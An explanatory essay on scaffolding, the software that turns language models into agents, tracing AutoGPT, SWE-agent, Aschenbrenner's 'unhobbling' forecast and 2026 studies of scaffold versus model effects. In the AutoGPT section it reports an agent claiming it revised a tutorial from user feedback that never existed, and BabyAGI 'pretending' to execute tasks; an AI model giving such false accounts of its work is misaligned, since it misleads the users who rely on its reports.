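# Scaffolding: the code that turns a language model into an agent

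## What is scaffolding, and how did it develop from AutoGPT to today's harnesses?

Scaffolding is the software around a language model that turns the model's text into actions. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it cannot open a file, run a program or visit a website. The scaffold builds the model's prompts, runs the tools specified in the model's output, records what has happened and controls when the model is called again. The model and scaffold together form an agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and repair software, are two of the best-known agents today.

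AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, defines scaffolding as code around a language model that adds to the model's abilities. This excludes fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes the same distinction, and counts as scaffolding anything from a single model with a web browser to a team of models that criticise each other's answers. The word has older meanings in education, where it is the temporary help a teacher gives a learner, and in software development, where it is the starter code a tool generates for a new application.

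### Scaffold and harness

The origin of the AI sense of "scaffolding" is unclear. AISafety.info points to an early use in *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a visual editor for joining several model calls into a chain, with the output of one call feeding the next. But the paper uses "scaffolds" to mean aids for the human designer, such as help with finding faults in a chain, rather than the chain itself.

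In April 2023, Millidge (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers*, described systems that wrap "a programmatic scaffold around an LLM core" (an LLM is a large language model). Millidge preferred "scaffolded" to "agentized" because many such programs are not agents. For example, a script that summarises a long book piece by piece, then summarises the summaries, is a scaffold but does not pursue a goal. Millidge also compared these systems to a computer, an analogy that is still useful. The model is the processor, the prompt is the working memory, an external database is the disk, and the scaffold is the program.

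Since about 2025, "harness" has been more common than "scaffolding". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, credits the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto and OpenAI with establishing the term "harness engineering". People still use the two words inconsistently. Hugging Face wrote a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), after one of its writers complained that people at a conference had given conflicting definitions of them. In the glossary's narrow sense, scaffolding is what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format), and the harness is the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. In the broad sense, the harness is everything except the model, which makes the two words synonyms. Anthropic uses the broad sense for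 Claude Code. The distinction matters mostly to people who train models.

### The agent loop

Nearly every agent scaffold runs some version of the same loop. The scaffold starts by building a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, and the record of everything that has happened so far. It then sends the prompt to the model. Codex does this with an ordinary web request to OpenAI's servers, which stream the reply back (*The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*, 2026).

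The reply is only text, so the scaffold has to work out whether it contains a request for action. Many models can write such a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and settings. A cruder scaffold just searches the reply for a command. If the scaffold finds nothing it can use, it can send the model an error message and ask again. Otherwise it runs the command, usually in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes do limited harm), and adds the output to the record.

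Each pass makes the record longer, and it has to fit into the context window, the text a model can take into account in one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, which can use up the window. So scaffolds cut old outputs, replace them with summaries, or save notes outside the prompt and fetch them later. Codex automatically compacts a conversation once it passes a set length, according to the press report *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works*.

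Finally, the scaffold either repeats the loop or stops. The loop usually continues until the model replies without calling a tool. A limit on spending or steps can also end it.

Many of these loops follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022. The model writes a short thought before each action, which gives it room to plan and change course. After the action, the scaffold returns an observation, so the model can base its next thought on what the computer did.

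Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a shopping program that fails one test. The test checks that a 10% discount on a price of 200 gives 180.

| Round | What the model writes | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thought (see the failure first) and a command to run the test | Runs the test and appends the output: expected 180, got 190 |
| 2 | A command to display the file with the discount function | Appends the file, which contains `return price - percent` |
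| 3 | An edit that replaces the line with `return price * (1 - percent / 100)` | Changes the file and appends a note that the edit succeeded |
| 4 | The command from round 1 again | Runs the test and appends the output: 1 passed |
| 5 | A sentence telling the user that the old code subtracted 10 instead of 10% | Finds no command, shows the sentence to the user and stops |

The model contributes only five short pieces of text. By round 4, its only evidence that an edit took place is the note in the prompt. If the scaffold had dropped that note, the model might well have proposed the same edit again. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same pattern in a real product, where the agent reads several files, runs the tests, makes an edit, runs the tests again, fixes a formatting complaint, and runs them once more.

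Guo and colleagues divide a harness into six parts. Observation, context, the control loop and actions are in the table. The fifth part is a store for plans, logs and files that must outlast the prompt. The sixth is a layer of verification and governance, which covers tests, permission requests, spending limits and ways to undo a step. The earliest popular agents had little verification or governance.

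### AutoGPT and BabyAGI, 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, posted AutoGPT on GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user gave the program a role and a list of goals. The scaffold had GPT-4 break the goals into tasks, put them in order and carry them out, using plug-ins for web browsing and other jobs. It put the model's own plan and self-criticism into the next prompt, so the user didn't have to type one.

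Such programs used a vector database for memory (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). A vector database stores passages of text as lists of numbers, with passages of similar meaning close together, so the scaffold can look up old results relevant to the current task. The programs needed this because GPT-4's context window then held about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words.

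Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, modelled BabyAGI on an investor's working day, which he described as doing the first task on a list, adding new tasks as they come up, and reordering the list at night. Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes the resulting loop of task creation, execution and prioritisation, with each result stored in a vector database. Nakajima's first version did not act on the world. According to the *BabyAGI User Guide* from the software project LangChain, the agent could "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

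People still expected a great deal. AutoGPT rose to the top of GitHub's trending list, and users posted videos of agents looking for sales leads or preparing podcasts. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a 2023 essay on the Alignment Forum, assumed that such wrappers would improve language models and asked only how much and how easily. Part of the reasoning was that training a new model is expensive, while anyone with a laptop could try out a new scaffold, so progress should be quick. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT*, expected large jumps in capability as the parts improved, and thought it safer to turn weak models into agents early than to meet strong agents suddenly later. But Mowshowitz said AutoGPT had accomplished "nothing" so far, then qualified this slightly by adding that some users found it handy for market research.

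Hands-on tests went poorly. In April 2023, a reviewer for Tom's Hardware had AutoGPT build a three-page website for an invented company, which took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. The reviewer had specified that the company collected no user data, but the privacy policy listed data it would collect. In another session, AutoGPT generated a plan to test a tutorial on a group of users, and ten seconds later generated a message that it had revised the text based on their feedback, although there were no users. When told to write five tutorials, BabyAGI wrote one, replaced the whole task list, and started again at number one, until the reviewer shut it down.

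In each of these failures, the model wrote something false, no tool or test contradicted it, and the false statement went into the record that the model used for its next step. AutoGPT's "criticism" stage did not protect against this, because the criticism came from the same model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later found that AutoGPT did worse than a basic agent. According to AISafety.info, scaffolding did not bring the rapid progress that some people had hoped for.

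### How errors compound

Long tasks were hard because the chance of failure grows with each step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a failed step, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. An agent that is 95% reliable per step therefore completes 50 steps about 8% of the time. At 99% reliability, it completes them about 61% of the time. It needs roughly 98.6% reliability per step for an even chance of completing all 50.

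Real agents break both assumptions, with opposite effects. They can repair mistakes. In the discount example, a failed test in round 4 would have revealed a wrong edit in round 3. But their mistakes are not independent, because a bad step stays in the record and misleads the model in later steps. Wu and colleagues warned of "cascading errors" as early as 2022. Millidge argued that long chains of model calls would need something like the error-correcting codes that protect computer memory.

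An agent can get through 50 steps in two ways: its model can make fewer mistakes, or its scaffold can catch them early. In 2024, researchers at Princeton focused on the scaffold.

### SWE-agent and the agent-computer interface, 2024

Programmers do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Language models could use a shell too, but badly. Changing a few lines in the middle of a file took an awkward command, and a successful edit produced no output to show the model what it had done. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) argued that a language model is a new kind of computer user and should have software designed for it. The paper used the term "agent-computer interface" for the set of commands available to the model and the format of the feedback it receives.

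Their file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. An edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A linter (a program that finds errors in code without running it) checks each edit before it takes effect. If the edit would break the syntax, the scaffold discards it and shows the model the error with a prompt to try again. A search returns at most 50 matches, and if there are more, the scaffold shows a message telling the model to use a more specific search. The scaffold shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each.

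The test was SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problem reports from Python projects. A solution counts only if the project's own tests pass. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the problems. The previous best system, which fetched relevant files and had a model write a fix in one go, had solved 3.8%.

The comparison with a plain shell used the same model on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. With a worked demonstration in the prompt, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the tasks and an agent with only the shell solved 11.0%. Without the demonstration, they solved 16.3% and 7.3%. The interface therefore added about 7 points with a demonstration and 9 without. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points is a little generous, because it compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to the shell-only agent without one.

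Yang and colleagues also changed the interface one piece at a time:

| Version of the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| Full history of outputs kept | 15.0% |

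Three points on this test is only nine tasks, so I would not rely on the small gaps. Strikingly, the agent did worse with a search tool that stepped through matches one by one, much as a human's text editor does, than with no search tool at all, because the model tended to page through every match until it ran out of money or context.

The records of these runs also show how errors compound. An attempt at an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a single failed edit. Strings of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved tasks on the smaller set, even with the error check in place.

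### Smaller loops and trained models

By 2025 the SWE-bench team was asking how much of this apparatus a stronger model still needed. Its answer was *mini-swe-agent*, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It drops the special viewer, the editor and the search commands, and gives the model only a shell. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) points out that the program does not use the fixed tool-call format either. It picks the command out of the model's reply, runs it and repeats. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, this loop solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the test that people had checked for fairness. That score is not directly comparable with the earlier 18% on SWE-bench Lite, because the tasks differ. Still, a bare shell, once a handicap, was now good enough. SWE-bench now uses mini-swe-agent to compare models because it adds so little of its own.

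In between, it was mostly the models that changed. One change directly affected scaffolds, because developers began to train models inside the loop. For the discount bug, a training program would have the model attempt the repair many times, running the full loop of commands and outputs each time. It would then score each run, for instance by whether the test passes, and adjust the weights to make the choices in high-scoring runs more likely. This is reinforcement learning. With enough different tasks, a model can learn to look at the error first, rerun the test after an edit, and try something else when a command fails. Guo and colleagues call this internalisation, because planning, tool use and recovery move from the scaffold into the weights. The scaffold still has to supply the computer, the stored state and the safety controls.

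Screen use developed in a similar way. In 2024 Yang and colleagues wrote that models lacked the visual understanding to operate graphical programs directly, which was one reason to give them text commands. Researchers have since trained models to operate these programs. The model receives a screenshot and writes an action such as a click at a given position, the scaffold carries it out, and the next prompt contains a new screenshot. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test environment that combines coding with screen use, lists UI-TARS, which learned to act from screenshots, and OpenCUA, which supplies human demonstrations along with trained models. OpenAI built computer use into its general model GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

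The scaffolds in everyday products are nonetheless large. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) compares a teaching example of about 600 lines with four open-source harnesses, all of them much larger. The extra code handles guardrails, sessions that last beyond one conversation, and more elaborate memory. One of the four, OpenClaw, connects to more than 30 chat channels. The talk *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026) lists similar features in Codex: tools that stay open between steps, approvals for risky commands, compaction, and loops that keep working towards a goal. These loops resemble what AutoGPT attempted, but they use a far better model and run in a sandbox.

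Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, distinguishes the harness that a coding agent's maker builds in from the outer harness that a programming team adds for its own project. The outer harness contains guides, such as written rules that the model reads before it acts, and sensors, such as tests and linters that give it feedback afterwards. Böckeler recommends that users write error messages for the model and include repair instructions, an idea SWE-agent used earlier.

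How easily a harness can be separated from its model is less clear than the diagrams suggest. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the command-line version of Codex as model-agnostic, because it reaches the model through an open interface that others can adopt. Hugging Face lists Codex and Claude Code among the products that are tightly coupled to their maker's own models. Both descriptions are fair. Codex can be connected to another model, but OpenAI and Anthropic each design and tune their harness and models together, and a model from elsewhere has not had that tuning.

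## Did Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" argument get scaffolding right?

When a company tunes a model and its harness together, it is hard to tell which of the two made the agent better. The best-known forecast of AI agents grouped both kinds of improvement under one term, "unhobbling". It appeared in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argued that AI models were "hobbled", meaning that they had abilities nobody could yet put to use. Aschenbrenner predicted that extra training, tools and scaffolding would "unhobble" them and turn chatbots into something like coworkers by 2027. That prediction has held up well so far, but his evidence for scaffolding in particular has not.

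### Counting in tenfold steps

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps. A hundredfold increase is two steps, and a threefold increase is about half a step. He tracks two trends this way. The computing power used to train a leading model grows by about half a step a year. Better training methods add another half step, since each year a model of a given quality needs only about a third of the computing power it needed the year before.

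He estimated that the two trends together added 4.5 to 6 tenfold steps between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected 3 to 6 more by the end of 2027, and his best guess was 5, a factor of 100,000.

Unhobbling comes on top of this. It covers improvements beyond a better base model (the raw model after its first, most expensive round of training), often at a small fraction of that first round's cost. It does not appear in his graph of tenfold steps. Instead it explains changes in what kind of thing a model is: from base model to chatbot by 2023, and from chatbot to agent by 2027. Scaffolding is one of six items on his list:

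| Item | What changes | Evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (training towards answers that people prefer) | The weights | Human raters liked a small model with it as much as one over 100 times larger without it |
| Chain of thought (reasoning in writing before answering) | The prompt | Worth a more than tenfold increase in compute on maths and reasoning |
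| Scaffolding | The software around the model | Results on two programming tests, HumanEval and SWE-bench |
| Tools | The software, and often the weights | ChatGPT can browse the web and run code |
| Context length | The model | From 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Later post-training | The weights | GPT-4 rose from about 50% to 72% on a test of competition maths |

Aschenbrenner describes scaffolding fairly narrowly, as one model making a plan, another proposing solutions, and another criticising them. Under the wider definition, the scaffold also runs tools. Even so, much of his unhobbling list consists of changes to the model itself.

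### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common measure for such different techniques, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches some score using a technique such as chain of thought, and a model without the technique would need an estimated training compute of *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′/C*. A technique that lifts a model to the level of one trained with five times the compute has a gain of 5.

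Aschenbrenner cites typical gains of 5 to 30 times, the range in Epoch AI's summary of the paper. That is about 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 5 to log₁₀ 30). At half an order of magnitude a year, training compute would take between 17 months and three years to grow by as much.

These gains are large, but the range covers five kinds of technique, with very little data on scaffolding. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published results. Their summary table has three entries for scaffolding. They could not calculate a gain for two of them, and the third shows a gain of more than 10 for one agent on HumanEval.

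The measure cannot be applied to many agents. A bare model cannot run a program or open a web page, however much compute went into training it, so no *C′* exists. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead. They also suspect that gains shrink when developers combine several techniques on the same task, so multiplying the figures for the items on Aschenbrenner's list would probably overstate the total gain.

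### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 on HumanEval

Aschenbrenner writes that "simple scaffolding" lets GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The figure in Davidson and colleagues' table rests on a result of this kind from *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023). In their program, LATS, the model first writes a handful of tests for the problem and then five candidate solutions. The scaffold runs each candidate against those tests and adds the results to the prompt, along with any error messages and the model's comments on what went wrong. The search picks a promising candidate to build on and repeats the process for up to eight rounds. Only the candidate with the best score goes on to the real tests.

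So the search had no access to the real tests, but GPT-3.5 could write up to 40 programs per problem and get the results of running each one. Plain GPT-4 had one attempt and couldn't run any code. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the search used about 80 times as much compute per problem as a single answer. The result is good evidence that feedback helps, but I would not call the scaffold simple.

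The result also looks fragile. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran the program with two generations of OpenAI's models:

| Percentage of HumanEval solved | Zhou and colleagues | Rerun, 2024 models | Rerun, June 2023 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with LATS | 83.8 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 80.1 | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4 with LATS | 92.7 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
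| GPT-4 with up to five tries | not tested | 92.0 | 88.8 |

Plain GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 with LATS in both reruns. With the 2024 models it was also cheaper, costing $1.93 for the whole set, compared with $9.49 for GPT-3.5 with LATS. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the LATS code had marked some wrong answers as correct.

The last row of the table shows a much simpler scaffold, which runs the example tests that come with each problem and asks the model again if the code fails. A variant that made the model's answers more varied on later tries did as well as the best of the elaborate agents. On HumanEval, then, the gains came from testing the code and trying again. It remained unclear whether planning and self-criticism added anything, and Kapoor and colleagues thought they might still help on harder problems.

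Davidson and colleagues also estimate a gain of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. They call the figure very uncertain because they extrapolated it from only two data points. The test was also lenient, since the agent learned whether each answer was right and had up to 50 attempts.

### GPT-4 against Devin on SWE-bench

Aschenbrenner's other example is that GPT-4 solves about 2% of SWE-bench, while "with Devin's agent scaffolding it jumps to 14-23%". Devin is a software engineering agent from Cognition. The sentence implies that GPT-4 produced both results, but Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) does not support that. The report never names the models inside Devin, and its 1.96% baseline is the score of Claude 2, an Anthropic model. GPT-4 scored 1.7%, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment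 firm.

The conditions also differed. The baseline models received files that a search program had picked and wrote a fix in one go. Devin could look through the whole project, run code and revise its work for up to 45 minutes. It solved 79 of 570 problems, or 13.86%.

The 23% comes from a separate trial on 100 problems in which Devin also received the tests that decide whether a solution counts. Cognition calls this result "incomparable" with other scores. For one of the newly solved problems, the test requires an error message whose exact wording nobody could guess from the problem report.

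Some of the jump from 2% to 14% surely came from the scaffold, since an agent that can run its code has an advantage, but the comparison doesn't show how much. The SWE-agent experiments are better evidence for Aschenbrenner's point because they kept the model fixed.

### METR's experiment

The best evidence in the chapter is a METR experiment, published in March 2024, that compared the effects of training and better scaffolds. METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. In some, the agent had to repair a faulty server, fine-tune an image classifier, or keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Question answering made up more than half of the tasks by weight. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had levelled off.

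METR built four scaffolds:

- "Basic" picked commands out of the model's text and ran them in a shell or in Python.
- "Chat" used OpenAI's message format and its format for tool calls.
- "All tools" added file editing, web browsing, vision and tools for structured reasoning.
- "All tools + RM" had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a copy of the same model, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

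With the basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30%. METR then improved the scaffold for the June version, and the most elaborate agent reached 38%, though this 8-point gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total rise. The rest did not come from scaffolding alone, because METR had to train the reward model.

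Changing the scaffold could also hurt performance. In this experiment, both AutoGPT and a ReAct-type agent did worse than METR's basic agent.

Aschenbrenner reports the experiment fairly, as a rise from 5% for the base model to 20% for GPT-4 at its release, and then to nearly 40% through "better posttraining, tools, and agent scaffolding". But he does not say that half of the second rise also came from OpenAI's post-training. The experiment therefore supports unhobbling as a whole strongly, but scaffolding only weakly.

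The exact split is uncertain. METR spent only a day or two getting the base model to behave as an agent, so 5% may be too low. It kept some families of tasks only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences. It also expected further gains from more work, especially with full access to the weights. Every agent in the experiment had some scaffold, so METR measured what a more elaborate loop adds to a simple one. It did not test whether a model needs a loop, though GPT-4 could not have repaired a server without a scaffold.

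### Was the ability already there?

Critics of the essay complained that it treats unlike things as a single quantity. Nobody can count the effect of a scaffold the way they can count the operations in a training run from its records. Aschenbrenner concedes that unhobbling is the hardest category to quantify and is hard to put on one scale with the other two, but he still judges the gains to be roughly similar in size.

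It is also unclear why such gains should continue every year, as growth in compute has. Davidson and colleagues think some are one-off, such as the gain from having a model answer many times and taking the most common answer. Aschenbrenner himself says in an addendum that unhobblings are "likely finite".

The word "unhobbling" also implies that the model already has the ability. Aschenbrenner wrote of GPT-4 that "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there", but if he can attribute every failure to hobbling, no failure can count as evidence against that claim.

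One way to test the argument is to improve a model's scaffold without changing its weights. If the model then succeeds, it already had the underlying ability, as with SWE-agent's gains. When success takes a lot of new training, it is much harder to tell whether the training released an ability or created it. Aschenbrenner's own text suggests that long tasks need training. He writes that the model "just needs to learn a few extra skills", and adds in a footnote that this will take "a new kind of training".

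Some sceptics argued in 2024 that perhaps the models were less capable than they seemed and no scaffold could make up for it, since a year of work on AutoGPT and its successors had not produced effective agents. They were right about the scaffolds but underestimated how soon better models would make agents effective.

### Coworkers by 2027

Aschenbrenner expected that by the end of 2027 an agent would be able to join a company, read its documents, message colleagues, use ordinary software, and work independently for weeks to finish a project. He allowed that unhobbling might fall short and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots", but as of December 2026, a year before his date, agents are already more than that. They can operate a computer through its screen and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such tasks are still shorter than the projects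 lasting weeks that he expected, but these agents are much closer to the coworker he described than to the chatbots of 2024.

He named three changes that would get there. Scaffolds have probably helped most with what he called the onboarding problem, which is that a model starts a job without any information about it. Project rules and saved notes now supply some of that information. Longer context windows also help, but those come from the model's developer.

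The second change was to let models think for longer. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and that using millions would be like thinking for several months. He cited a finding that, in the board game Hex, 1.2 tenfold increases in compute during play can replace about one tenfold increase in training compute. If language models behaved similarly, four tenfold increases in thinking compute would be worth about three in training compute, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He presented this as a hypothetical, and a result from a board game is weak evidence that language models would behave the same way.

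Aschenbrenner was more accurate about the method. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their errors, and developers later trained models inside the agent loop. Computer use, the third change, also depended on training.

AutoGPT already ran GPT-4 in an outer loop in 2023, but the model still lost track of its task. Aschenbrenner wrote that developers needed to teach the model such a loop, and they did something close to that. Newer models' high scores with mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold, also suggest that the improvement came from training, because more elaborate scaffolding cannot explain them.

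## How much does a scaffold add, compared with a better model?

Researchers can measure what a scaffold contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold, then doing the reverse. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, with widely varying results. Changing the scaffold moved one model's success rate by 28 percentage points in one study, and another model's by less than 1 point in a different study. Much of this difference comes from what each study compared. Between well-built scaffolds, the gaps in success are usually small, and smaller than the gaps between models. But a scaffold that suits a model badly can halve its score, and scaffolds differ a great deal in cost.

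### Studies that find large effects

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026) that scaffolds explain more of the variation in agents' performance than models do, after controlling for price. They analysed public results from HAL, a leaderboard of agents' accuracy and cost that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues introduced in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026). HAL typically runs a model both in a scaffold specialised for the benchmark and in a generalist one, where the model acts by writing Python code.

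Gundlach and colleagues found that an agent's cost and the benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's. The scaffold sometimes also made a large difference to cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, a specialist scaffold could match the generalist one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. At the usual rate of decline, model prices would take about two years to fall that much.

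The result depends heavily on the choice of generalist scaffold, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, and the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Controlling for price also understates the effect of better models, because they tend to cost more and part of their advantage is attributed to price. The finding is therefore about value for money, and does not show that a new scaffold raises accuracy more than a new model does.

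In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model ran in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop; a planner-actor-rater design, with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing; and a planner-then-executor design, which writes a full plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault on the provider's side, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers.

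The ReAct loop also had different tools. It had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points combine the effects of the loop and its tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and in Starace's statistical model they helped Opus almost equally. Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan probably adds more when the model does not reason at length on its own.

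The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the study, are cleaner evidence. On the easier questions, it scored only 23% with planner-then-executor, clearly worse than with planner-actor-rater and the same tools. So the structure of the loop can change the score a lot, and more planning can lower it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested newer models and found gaps just as large. They paired five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the scaffold determined which of two leading models looked better:

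| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |

### Studies that find small effects

In February 2026, METR found no statistically significant difference between its own general-purpose scaffolds and two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex. People often suspect that METR underrates models by testing them in its own scaffolds, so it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR then resampled the results many times to see how often the product came out ahead. Claude Code beat a ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and takes the highest-rated one, in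 14.5%.

Claude Code did not do noticeably better with four times as many tokens. One likely reason is that Claude Code and Codex are both designed for a person to check in on the work. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to make further changes, although there was no user to reply.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software repairs. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The remaining 65% was almost all variation between runs on particular tasks. For two of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. The third, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% in its worst scaffold to 91.6% in its best.

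The model and the scaffold both explain little here because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left almost no room for either to make a difference. The model still mattered about nine times as much as the scaffold, and that ratio is more informative than either percentage.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on command-line tasks. Scores ranged from 38% to 50%. Changing the scaffold moved the score by 0 to 8 points, and changing the model moved it by 4 to 10. There were only 50 tasks, so an 8-point gap is a difference of four tasks.

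### Why the results disagree

| Study | What it compared | Largest effect within one model |
|---|---|---|
| Starace | A ReAct loop and two planning scaffolds, with different tools | 28 points |
| Li and colleagues | Four general scaffolds on hard command-line tasks | 27 points |
| Vats and Golev | Three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks | 8 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Three scaffolds on a nearly solved benchmark | 7.5 points |
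| METR | Commercial products and METR's own scaffolds | No significant difference |

Comparisons between scaffolds are noisy, because an agent run twice on the same tasks will not solve exactly the same ones, and most studies run each combination of model and scaffold once. Liu and Han measured this noise in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) by rerunning seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent with nothing changed. On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and rerunning the same scaffold also altered 13%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models. In 2024, SWE-agent's interface had beaten a plain shell by at least 7 points, so the advantage of elaborate tools on this kind of task has largely disappeared.

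Some differences between scaffolds are too large to be due to chance. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard problems with a DeepSeek model.

Many of these exceptions have mundane causes. OpenCode does not continue a reply that hits the length limit, and the Qwen model often hit it. PI's shell sets no default time limit, so 34 of its runs in Li and colleagues' study hung on a command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action. This ended 48 runs by Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Liu and Han cite another study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

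A scaffold can thus lower a good model's score more easily than it can raise a weak model's. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved only 3% to 10% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, depending on which of the four scaffolds it used. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were 43 to 54 points apart, while any one model's scores differed by 6 to 27 points between scaffolds. But on TUA-Bench, which covers more general terminal work, models differed by 4 to 15 points and scaffolds by 5 to 14. The five models scored close together there, so the scaffold mattered about as much as the model.

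The answer also depends on how much the models differ in strength. With Claude Code as the scaffold, Liu and Han's weakest model solved about a quarter of the hard problems and Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 80%. No change of scaffold in their study made nearly as large a difference. But a company choosing between two models of similar strength may gain more by testing a second scaffold than by picking the stronger model.

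### What scaffolds do to cost

The studies agree more about cost. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold, with little difference in success. The real ratio is probably smaller, because Goose's reported total works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that sends its instructions and history to the model each turn. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

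Liu and Han applied one price list to all scaffolds. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another. Cost depends on the length of the instructions sent with each step, the amount of history the scaffold keeps, and the number of steps the model takes.

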